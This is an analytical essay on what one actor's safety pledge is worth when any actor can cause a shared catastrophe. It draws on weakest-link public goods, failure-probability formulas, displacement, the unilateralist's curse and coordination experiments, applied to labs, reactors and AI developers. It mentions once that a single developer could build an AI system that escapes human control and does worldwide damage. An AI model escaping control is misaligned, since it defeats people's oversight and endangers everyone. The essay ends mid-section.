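# What one actor's safety pledge is worth when any single actor can cause the harm

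## When one failure is enough: the problem and its terms

A safety pledge, or safety assurance, is a statement by one actor that it will not do a dangerous thing, or will do it only with stated safeguards. States have made such pledges about weapons, and companies about their products. Judging what a pledge is worth is fairly simple when each actor can harm only itself or its own customers, but much harder when any one of several actors can harm everybody, because an actor that keeps its pledge is still exposed to those that never made one.

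Suppose that eight laboratories in eight countries keep live samples of a virus that spreads easily and often kills. An escape from any of them would start an epidemic in all eight countries. One laboratory then announces that it will handle the virus only behind airlocks and in sealed suits, and it keeps its word. This nearly eliminates one possible source of the epidemic, but seven remain, and the people who live next door to the careful laboratory can still catch a virus that escaped on the other side of the world. The pledge protects them partly by making that laboratory less likely to leak. The rest of its effect depends on the other seven, which may copy the precautions, ignore them, or take over work that has become slower and more expensive at the careful laboratory.

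Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, may be in a similar position. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI with general abilities, assumes that a catastrophe caused by one developer's misaligned system would harm the winner and the losers of the race alike. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's published safety policy, argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), coalitions are usually better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries. One developer's pledge may still be worth a good deal, but how much depends partly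 on what other actors do.

### Kinds of pledge, and how outsiders check them

A pledge is unilateral when an actor makes it without a matching promise from others. It is conditional when it binds only if others take a specified action, such as adopting the same safeguards. A pledge can be both. For example, a company may publicly promise to hold back a model for as long as its rivals hold back theirs, even though the rivals have made no such promise.

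The condition matters because it can change what others want to do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If one player promises to cooperate unconditionally, the other still gains by defecting. But if one player can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other has to choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, and so prefers to cooperate.

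Unilateral conditional promises are typically harder to construct. The agenda suggests this is probably because the actor must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. In safety matters they have another drawback, because a pledge requires nothing while its condition is unmet and so leaves the danger from the actor's own work unchanged. But if enough actors make them, conditional promises can add up to a common rule. The agenda's example is a compact among US states, in which each state promises to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same, so that no state has to go first alone.

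Either kind of pledge needs something to hold the actor to it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" devices, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones that remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats. Only the issuer's reputation backs a pledge made in a press release.

Verification is how outsiders can find out whether an actor is keeping its pledge. A UN background paper on security in outer space describes it as an agreed process in which monitors watch what the parties do, analysts work through the data, and the results inform a judgement of compliance. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, says verification also aims to deter would-be violators and build confidence, and notes that detection achieves little unless violators face clear consequences.

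A lone pledge fits this scheme awkwardly, since nobody else has agreed to a process and there is no treaty to breach. For such cases, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*. A state that wants to be believed takes its own measures to prove compliance to an international audience, following a detailed protocol and relying on open data instead of intelligence estimates, perhaps with independent observers present. It is less certain that AI developers could do the same. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, though physical inspection of data centres could often substitute for them. A company that pledges alone would have to admit the inspectors voluntarily.

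### Sum, minimum and maximum

In economics, a public good is a benefit that everyone shares and nobody can be excluded from, such as safety from an epidemic. How much a single contribution to a public good achieves depends on how the contributions combine, and in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways they can. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the walls of a city.

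Under the summation rule, the shared good is the total of what everyone contributes. Varian's city has a single wall, and its strength depends on the combined work of all the builders. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) uses the usual modern example, cutting greenhouse gases. One country's cuts help, but they aren't enough if the others keep polluting.

Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a sea wall along their own stretch of shore. Once the sea rises above the lowest section of wall, it floods the whole island.

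The best-shot rule is the opposite and counts only the largest contribution. Here the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters. Defence against asteroids works like this, because one successful interception protects every country.

With x₁ to xₙ for the contributions and X for the shared good, the three rules are:

- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
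- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A harm that any single actor can cause falls under the weakest-link rule. Each actor's precautions contribute to a shared good, the safety of all, and the least careful actor sets its level for everyone. This situation is called the weakest-link condition. In Brooks's example, an islander who builds a dyke higher than the neighbour's gains no extra protection, so an islander who knows the neighbour's plans stops at the neighbour's height. Game theorists study the same structure as the minimum-effort game, in which each player's reward falls with their own effort and rises with the lowest effort in the group. The game has many stable outcomes, some far worse for all the players than others.

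In Varian's model, if care is more burdensome for some people than for others, adding people makes a system less reliable under the weakest-link rule but more reliable under the summation rule. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds care very burdensome, and under the weakest-link rule that person's level of care determines the result. If everyone is identical, the size of the group doesn't affect the weakest-link result.

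A careful, well-meaning actor can also be the weak link. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all want the common good and who each estimate, with some random error, whether an initiative would serve it. If the initiative is actually harmful, a single agent who overestimates its value by enough will launch it, and the chance that this happens rises with the number of agents. In their worked example, where the harm is as large as the typical error, four agents bring the probability of a mistaken launch to about one half. Similarly, when a joint effort needs every agent's cooperation, a single agent who underestimates its value enough to refuse can spoil it.

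Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as a historical case. By their account, probably only four governments knew its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did harm on balance, but the four governments could not keep the secret by staying silent once a fifth party had worked it out and decided to publish.

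Most real dangers involve chance, so a careful actor's pledge can reduce the risk even when somebody else is more careless. The weakest-link rule, taken literally, would make that pledge worthless. If each of the eight laboratories has some probability of a leak in a given year, eliminating one source of leaks lowers the total risk by an amount that depends on how risky the other seven are.

Brooks raises a different objection, that the islanders of Anarchia are less helpless than the story suggests. An owner can build a dyke around all of their land, including the inland boundary. On a square island divided between two owners, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, but it keeps the owner's land dry whatever the neighbour does. A country that could vaccinate its whole population against the escaped virus would have the same kind of protection. The weakest-link condition holds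 in full only where no such private defence exists or nobody can afford one.

### Direct value and the effect on others

The direct value of a pledge is how much it lowers total risk if nobody else changes their conduct. Its effect on others is how much other actors' responses change total risk. The worth of the pledge combines the two. Because those responses can raise or lower risk, even a faithfully kept pledge may leave the world no safer. UNIDIR (2026) similarly separates the measure, the response and the impact in its case studies of unilateral arms-control initiatives, including the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

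There is reason to doubt that others will respond well if left to themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes several of the gravest AI risks as collective-action problems, because a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage while the benefit goes to society at large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed. A developer that copied another's safety pledge would face the same disadvantage.

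*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. In the main scenario, the racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but only partly, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The rivals' response helps in this model, though much less than a common rule would. It may not help in general, because it depends on how the prize rewards early arrival.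 Gan offers the figures as an illustration, not an estimate of the actual danger.

The model lets other actors respond to a pledge only by changing speed, but a pledge can influence them in other ways. Some may follow the example because they also want to be seen as responsible. An actor that adopts a safeguard and goes on working much as before shows that the safeguard is practical. Staff and customers can press other companies to match the promise, and can leave those that refuse. Legislators can base a law on it, which then binds actors who would never have volunteered. Displacement works against these effects. It occurs when activity that one actor refuses or abandons moves to others, as when a customer turned away by one supplier goes to the next. A less careful rival may also use the delay to take the lead.

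Most of the ways a pledge can help work better with verification, because a competitor who suspects the pledge is a bluff has little reason to match it. Only evidence of what happened after particular pledges can show how strong these effects are. For AI, that record is short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

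### Mixed cases

Real cases rarely fit one rule exactly. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) described a family of rules that lie between the sum and the minimum. Each is a weighted sum of the contributions, with weights assigned by rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is one, the rule is the ordinary sum; if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, it is the weakest link. If three islanders build dykes of one, two and three metres, and the weights are 1, ½ and ¼ in that order, the shared protection is 2.75. Another metre on the lowest dyke adds 1 to that total and another metre on the highest adds ¼, so care by the most careful actor still counts, but it counts least. Later writers have divided the rules more finely, and a presentation at UN DESA (2023), the UN's economic and social affairs department,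 lists eight.

Damage to the ozone layer adds up across emitters, so a country that stops releasing ozone-depleting chemicals reduces the damage in proportion to what it used to release, even if every other country continues. A pathogen, by contrast, can spread widely from a single source. Orbital debris shares features of both, since each destroyed satellite adds fragments to the total, and one bad collision can endanger every nation's spacecraft in the same orbits.

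Different AI harms fall under different rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Each such system can add victims, so a developer that blocks these images may spare some people even if its competitors don't, although some users will go elsewhere. By contrast, it takes only one developer to build a system that escapes human control and does damage worldwide.

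## How much risk one safe actor removes

Suppose that several actors each have some probability of causing the same catastrophe over the next ten years, and that one failure is enough. Call these probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If the failures are independent, meaning that one actor's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody fails is the product of each actor's chance of not failing. The total risk is whatever remains:

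P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied this formula to laboratories that study dangerous viruses. A US government report had listed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years of work, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18 percent chance of at least one escape.

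Now let actor i become perfectly safe, and write Q for the chance that none of the others fails. The total risk was 1 − (1 − pᵢ)Q and becomes 1 − Q. The difference is the direct value of the pledge:

direct value = pᵢ × Q

This is the probability that actor i would have been the only cause of the harm. If somebody else would have caused it too, actor i's care could not have prevented it. Engineers call this quantity a component's "improvement potential". Rausand's *Component Importance* defines it as the gain in a system's reliability from replacing one component with a perfect one. In Klotz and Sylvester's example, each laboratory has about a 2 percent chance of an escape over the ten years, and making one of them perfectly safe lowers the total risk by about 1.7 percentage points.

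No real actor becomes perfectly safe, so Rausand also defines a "credible" improvement potential, which uses the best component that engineers could realistically install. A pledge that lowers an actor's probability from pᵢ to p′ is worth (pᵢ − p′) × Q. Both probabilities can be hard to estimate. The virologist Ron Fouchier, citing numerous precautions, put the chance of an escaped infection from his own laboratory at one in a million per year. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, compared this with the two in a thousand that government statistics suggest for laboratories of that class, which is 2,000 times as high. The precautions removed nearly all of an ordinary laboratory's risk if Fouchier is right, but very little if the general figure applies to his laboratory too.

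### Five actors, one pledge at a time

The table shows what happens when five equally dangerous actors become perfectly safe one after another.

| Actors that have pledged | Total risk, 10% each | Points removed by the latest pledge | Total risk, 50% each | Points removed by the latest pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | – | 96.9% | – |
| 1 | 34.4% | 6.6 | 93.8% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 7.3 | 87.5% | 6.3 |
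| 3 | 19.0% | 8.1 | 75.0% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.0% | 9.0 | 50.0% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 0% | 10.0 | 0% | 50.0 |

Each pledge removes more risk than the one before, because fewer actors remain who could cause the harm anyway. When the actors are very dangerous, the last pledge removes sixteen times as much risk as the first, but when each actor has only a 10 percent chance of causing the harm, it removes about 1.5 times as much.

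A lone pledge is nearly worthless only if the other actors are nearly certain to cause the harm. When all the probabilities are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so the situation resembles the summation rule more than the weakest-link rule. If eight laboratories each have a 0.2 percent chance of a leak this year, a pledge by one of them removes almost an eighth of the total risk.

It also matters who makes the pledge. If one actor has a 30 percent chance of causing the harm and another has a 10 percent chance, making the more dangerous one safe removes 27 percentage points of risk, while making the other safe removes only 7. Pledges therefore remove less risk if the actors most willing to make them were already careful.

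Each pledge is worth more when other actors are also safe, and this affects what actors choose to do. Heal and Kunreuther (2002) show this in *You Can Only Die Once* with an example of two small neighbouring countries. Each has a nuclear reactor with a 10 percent chance of a meltdown. A meltdown in either country would cost each of them 1,000, and a second one would do no further damage. Safeguards that eliminate the risk from a country's own reactor save that country 100 if the neighbour's reactor is safe, but only 90 if it isn't. If the safeguards cost 95, each country will install them only if it expects the other to do the same. A country that installs them alone would also save its neighbour 90, bringing the total saving to 180, but a country that counts only its own losses won't do it.

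An actor's private incentive to take precautions can almost disappear when many others are unprotected. In a computer network where any infected machine can infect the rest, Heal and Kunreuther find that the gain from protecting a single machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. But when actors differ, one of them may endanger the others so much that precautions become worthwhile for everyone else once it takes them. If such an actor exists, it is the one whose lack of precautions imposes the largest expected losses on others. Where no single actor is enough, a small group may be. *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group that can make precautions worthwhile for the rest is also the cheapest to persuade.

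### Shared causes and the least careful actor

These figures all assume independence, an assumption Miziuła and Navarro call unrealistic in many practical situations in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*. Laboratories that buy their sealed suits from the same manufacturer may all have leaking suits at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which Rausand describes as several items failing because of a single shared cause and a mechanism that links them.

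The direct value of a pledge is still the chance that the actor would have been the only cause, but multiplying the separate probabilities no longer gives that chance. Suppose that each of the five actors still has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm, but half of this comes from a shared fault with a 5 percent chance of making them all fail. The total risk is now 27.5 percent instead of 41.0, and successive pledges remove 4.0, 4.3, 4.5, 4.7 and 10 percentage points. A lone pledge is worth less than before because the shared fault could still make the other four fail. If the whole 10 percent came from the shared fault, the first four pledges would remove no risk.

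An actor that finds the shared fault and tells the others how to repair it can remove much more risk. In this example, repairing the fault everywhere removes 3.8 points, nearly as much as making one actor perfectly safe. An actor that becomes perfectly safe and also shares the repair removes 8.1 points, twice as much as if it kept the discovery to itself.

Dependence is also easy to get wrong in practice. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the US Department of Homeland Security first put the chance of a release from a planned laboratory in Kansas at about 70 percent over 50 years, then revised it to 0.11 percent. A National Research Council committee criticised the new figure, partly for how the department had treated dependencies.

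A hostile party ties the actors together more tightly still. A thief who wants the virus will look for the laboratory with the worst locks, so better locks anywhere else change nothing. This is the weakest-link rule in its literal form, and Varian's model of system reliability shows how actors behave under it. Two actors choose how much effort to spend on safety, x₁ and x₂. Each unit of effort costs actor i an amount cᵢ, and the actor gains vᵢ if the system holds. The probability that it holds, P, depends only on the lower effort, so actor i's expected payoff is

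vᵢ × P(min(x₁, x₂)) − cᵢxᵢ

Like the islanders with their dykes, each actor matches the other's effort up to a limit, beyond which the burden of more care outweighs its benefit to that actor. Any shared level of effort up to the lower of their two limits is stable, including no effort.

Suppose P, the chance that the system holds, is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lower of the two actors' efforts, and both pay the same for each unit of effort. An actor whose benefit is ten times the unit cost would want a 90 percent chance that the system holds, while one whose benefit is four times the unit cost would stop at 75 percent. Voluntary effort then cannot raise P above 75 percent, although 86 percent would be best for the two actors together.

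A pledge by the more careful actor to go beyond the other's level has no direct value here, but it can still influence others. Varian also considers the case where one actor moves first and the other can see its choice. The only equilibrium is then the best of the voluntary ones, 75 percent in the illustration, because the first mover knows that the other will match it up to the lower ceiling. Setting an example can thus help the pair avoid a needlessly bad outcome, but it cannot raise the ceiling of the actor that cares less.

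Varian finds that a negligence rule can sustain the level of effort that is best for the actors jointly. Under this rule, an actor pays for the other's losses only if its care fell short of a legal standard. Strict liability, which applies however careful the actor was, generally does not sustain that level.

### What a delay is worth

One actor's safety pledge can delay the harm, even if the remaining dangerous actors are almost certain to cause it eventually. An actor's hazard, λ, is the rate at which it causes the harm, given that the harm has not yet happened. If the actors' hazards are constant and independent, the total hazard, Λ, is their sum. The chance of getting through t years without the harm is then e^(−Λt), and the expected time until it happens is 1/Λ.

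Five actors with a hazard of 0.1 a year each have a total hazard of 0.5, so the expected wait before harm is 2 years. If one of them becomes safe, the total falls to 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 2.5 years. Over ten years, that pledge reduces the chance of harm only from 99.3 to 98.2 percent. Each further pledge adds more time than the last, lengthening the expected wait to 3.3, then 5, then 10 years.

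One actor's pledge delays the harm by less when there are many actors. In *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, Klotz calculated that 42 laboratories working on potential pandemic pathogens had an 80 percent chance of at least one escape within 12.8 years. Assuming constant hazards, closing one of the 42 would extend that period by just under four months. Klotz has since called the 2012 estimates of this risk out of date, according to The Wire Science. Others dispute that the risk was ever that high.

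Delay matters most when somebody is using the time to build a defence. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) argued for delaying the identification of viruses that could serve as pandemic weapons for long enough to build sufficient defences. Suppose those defences would take three years to build and would then end the danger. If five actors each have a hazard of 0.1 per year, the chance of avoiding harm until then is 22 percent. With four actors it is 30 percent. The pledge multiplies the chance by e^(0.3), or about 1.35, however dangerous the other actors are. A delay also gives others time to make pledges, but it is worth much less if nobody uses the time or if the remaining actors become more dangerous every year.

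### When the work moves elsewhere

The calculations so far leave out displacement. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of a household that puts up a sign announcing its burglar alarm, which sends the burglar to another house. Something similar happens when one AI company turns down a military contract and a competitor signs it. Displacement is part of a pledge's effect on others, but it can completely cancel the direct value, so the two should be considered together.

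Suppose that an actor with hazard λ stops an activity, that a fraction r of the activity moves to others, and that they carry it out k times as dangerously. The hazard λ disappears and a new hazard of rkλ takes its place:

net gain = λ(1 − rk)

An actor's withdrawal raises the total hazard whenever rk exceeds 1. If 80 percent of its work moves to actors who are one and a half times as dangerous, rk is 1.2, and the hazard rises by a fifth of what the actor used to contribute. In the five-actor example, the total goes from 0.5 to 0.52 a year, and the expected wait falls from 2 years to about 1.9. If only half of the work moved, rk would be 0.75, and the withdrawal would still lower the hazard somewhat.

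Stopping an activity and doing it more safely can therefore have very different results. An actor that keeps its work and reduces its hazard to a fraction s of the old level displaces nothing, and the gain is λ(1 − s). Safeguards may make the work slower or more expensive, though, so some customers may leave. If a fraction r of the work moves for that reason, the gain is

λ(1 − (1 − r)s − rk)

If safeguards remove 80 percent of the hazard but drive 10 percent of the work to actors who are 1.5 times as dangerous, the total hazard falls by 0.67λ. Stopping altogether raises it by 0.2λ if 80 percent of the work moves to those actors. Stopping is better when few others could take on the work, or when no safeguard makes much difference. If only 20 percent of the work moved after a complete stop, the total hazard would fall by 0.7λ, slightly more than with the safeguards.

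The value of r is hard to know. Effective Altruism Concepts illustrates replaceability, the idea that somebody else will act if one person doesn't, with a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations in a job that another surgeon would otherwise have filled. It adds that how far replaceability applies is often unclear. The value of r may be close to one for a single vacancy with many qualified applicants, but it may be far lower, at least for some years, for work that only a handful of organisations can do.

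### "If I don't, someone else will"

People have long used displacement to excuse work that they think should not happen at all. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truly, that somebody else would take the job. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

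1. It would be better if nobody did this work.
2. If the scientist refuses, somebody else will do it.
3. The replacement will do just as much harm.
4. Refusing has no other good effects, and accepting has no other bad ones.
5. Only consequences determine whether an act is wrong.

It follows that taking the job makes nothing worse, and so is not wrong.

The scientist assumes that r and k in the displacement formula are both one, so the net gain from refusing is zero. If the post might stay empty (r below one) or the next candidate is less able (k below one), refusing reduces the harm. If the next candidate would be more zealous (k above one), refusing increases it. Glover considers a scientist who takes the job in order to work as slowly as possible without being dismissed, and who is therefore betting that k is above one. Glover doubts that this is wise, because someone who practises deception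 at work for years may find it hard to avoid deceiving people outside work.

Most of Glover's reply concerns the missing side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not intend to do. Accepting would lend the work some respectability among colleagues, while refusing on principle does a little to discredit it and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when a small party's votes persuade more people that it could win. None of these effects appear in λ(1 − rk), which counts only the harm that moves from one actor to another.

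Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might influence many. The same presumably goes for companies and states, so a pledge should have larger side effects when a prominent actor makes it.

Others reject the premise that only consequences count. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Someone who holds this principle can refuse the job even if the replacement would do more damage. Glover is sceptical because other people are likely to suffer so that the refuser can avoid doing wrong. Whatever its moral merits, such a refusal makes nobody safer when rk is above one.

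A different excuse is that the harm will happen anyway because others are already causing it, even if none of them would take over the actor's work. Stopping alone reduces the risk by pᵢ × Q, where Q is the chance that nobody else causes the harm, so the excuse succeeds only if Q is close to zero. If two actors are both certain to cause the harm, neither can reduce the risk by stopping alone, but they can eliminate it by stopping together. This structure has worried philosophers because, as Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, a theory that judges acts by their results seems unable to condemn any single act in it. Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, describe climate change as a case where concerted efforts matter but one person's efforts alone are merely burdens. When harm is a matter of chance, one actor's pledge rarely achieves so little. Even if five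 actors each have a 50 percent chance of causing the harm, the first pledge lowers the total risk by about three percentage points.

A contribution to harm can matter even when it is too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any one villager this time, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a share of it. By the same reasoning, an actor that stops contributing to such a harm removes its share.

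### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

The arithmetic is the same for the well-meaning agents whom Bostrom and colleagues describe, and whose problem they call the unilateralist's curse. If an initiative is in fact harmful and each of N agents has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging and doing the harmful thing, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 65 percent.

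One agent who promises in advance never to act alone lowers the 65 percent risk by 3.9 percentage points. The promise has no direct value if the agent makes it after studying the initiative and deciding against it, because that agent was not going to launch it anyway. The danger comes from the most enthusiastic agent, who is the least likely to make such a promise once the agents have made their estimates.

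Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should reduce their readiness to act alone by enough to lift the curse. One way is for each agent to require a higher estimate before acting. In their model, where errors are as large as the typical spread in the true value of initiatives, the estimate should be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two agents, and at least a full standard deviation above zero with four. Alternatively, the ten agents can let one of them decide for all, which cuts the risk from 65 to 10 percent even if they choose that agent arbitrarily. If they act only on a majority vote and their errors are independent, the risk drops to about one in 7,000.

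In 1974, American biologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for the work.

A private promise by one person is much weaker. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. Other scientists were doing similar experiments, so the secret also depended on their silence. When war broke out, Rotblat came to think Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which led to the British atomic project.

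One serious objection to discouraging people from acting alone is that much of what later generations count as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted them down. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and they concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They answer that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the unilateralist's curse happened to offset some of the damage. A reply to them, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on their concession about the historical record.

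The objection is weaker against a pledge by one agent among many. Suppose again that each of ten agents is right nine times out of ten. If the initiative is beneficial, at least one of the other nine will almost certainly recognise this and launch it, so little is lost when one agent abstains. If it is harmful, the abstention lowers the chance that someone launches it by 3.9 percentage points. But when only one agent is able or willing to act, as may have been true of Ellsberg, abstaining from a beneficial initiative forfeits the benefit, because nobody else will provide it.

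## Laboratory groups in which the lowest contribution decides

Whether other actors follow a pledge depends on their incentives, which a modest change in the price of safety can completely alter. This example returns to Heal and Kunreuther's two neighbouring countries, where each reactor has a 10 percent chance of a meltdown that would cost both countries 1,000. The table shows one country's expected loss, including its spending on safeguards, at two safeguard prices.

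| The country's choice | Neighbour installs safeguards | Neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Install, at a price of 95 | 95 | 195 |
| Install, at a price of 110 | 110 | 210 |
| Don't install | 100 | 190 |

When safeguards cost 95, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries install them and one in which neither does. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer the first, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the neighbour will do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the hunt, though any of them can leave to catch a rabbit.

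When safeguards cost 110, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves money by leaving safeguards out whatever its neighbour does, but if both leave them out, each loses 190 instead of the 110 it would lose if both installed them.

Suppose one country installs its safeguards publicly and irreversibly. If safeguards cost 95, the neighbour installs them too, because its loss would otherwise be 100. The first country's loss then falls from 190 to 95. If safeguards cost 110, the neighbour declines, and the first country loses 210, which is 20 more than if it had done nothing. Its pledge still lowers the chance of a meltdown from 19 to 10 percent, but the neighbour has no reason to follow unless something changes its payoffs, such as a penalty or a promise that depends on the neighbour's conduct. Repeated dealings can also help. Dasdan (2026) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity*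 that they can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish defection.

Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold. Those conditions may hold for some safeguards and not others. A developer that could be ruined by a catastrophe might want to match a rival's cheap pre-release test but not a year's pause that would lose it the market. The same companies would then be in a stag hunt over the test and a prisoner's dilemma over the pause.

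### The collapse of large groups

The minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with many players and several levels of effort. Its classic experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. A student's earnings in dollars for the round were

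0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players prefer the equilibrium at 7. But a player who chooses 7 could earn only 10 cents, instead of the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1.

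In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) describes groups of 14 to 16 students who played ten rounds, normally learning after each round only the lowest number chosen in their group. Their choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the students had reached 1, which was by then the most common choice in every group.

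The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free by dropping the charge of 10 cents per unit, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth round. Within five rounds of the charge returning, 84 percent were at 1, even though they had just watched almost everyone choose 7. A record of good conduct from a time when it was free is apparently poor evidence of what people will do once it costs them something.

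Some of the same students then played in pairs for the same payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 percent of the students reached 7 within seven rounds. When everyone changed partners after each round, choices showed no clear trend. A player who keeps the same partner has a reason to choose a high number even after a disappointing round, because the partner may respond to it in the next one.

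In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others before choosing a high number. Suppose that every other player will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs more than 50 percent confidence in that person, while a player with 15 others who decide independently needs more than 95 percent confidence in each.

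The lowest-number rule also matters, apart from group size, because one timid player can pull the minimum all the way down but hardly changes the median. In related experiments that Crawford describes, players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median number was higher and their own number was close to it. With few exceptions, these groups settled on the median they started with.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) compared free riding, or enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it, under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who contributes less than the others reduces the good for themselves too, and the most under the best-shot rule, where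 one large contribution serves everyone. The results strongly confirmed this prediction when players moved in sequence. When players moved simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

Group size explains most of the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer's games had two players. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) write in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that groups of two do well and groups of three fairly well, but that contributions in larger groups typically fall fast. Under the weakest-link rule, players are not tempted to free ride, but they still fear that someone else will fall short, and that fear grows with each added player.

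### Going first

A leader who publicly chooses a number before the others is the closest laboratory equivalent of an actor that has already carried out a unilateral pledge. In Varian's two-actor model, going first guarantees the best voluntary outcome, but with three followers it guarantees much less, because each follower must still trust the other two.

Cartwright and colleagues tested this at the University of Kent with 108 participants and the Texas payoff rule. Groups of four played ten rounds in each of three versions of the game. In one, everybody chose simultaneously. In another, the computer picked a leader at random each round. In the third, whoever chose first became the leader. Some participants played the simultaneous game in groups of three instead. After each round, players learned only the lowest number and their own earnings.

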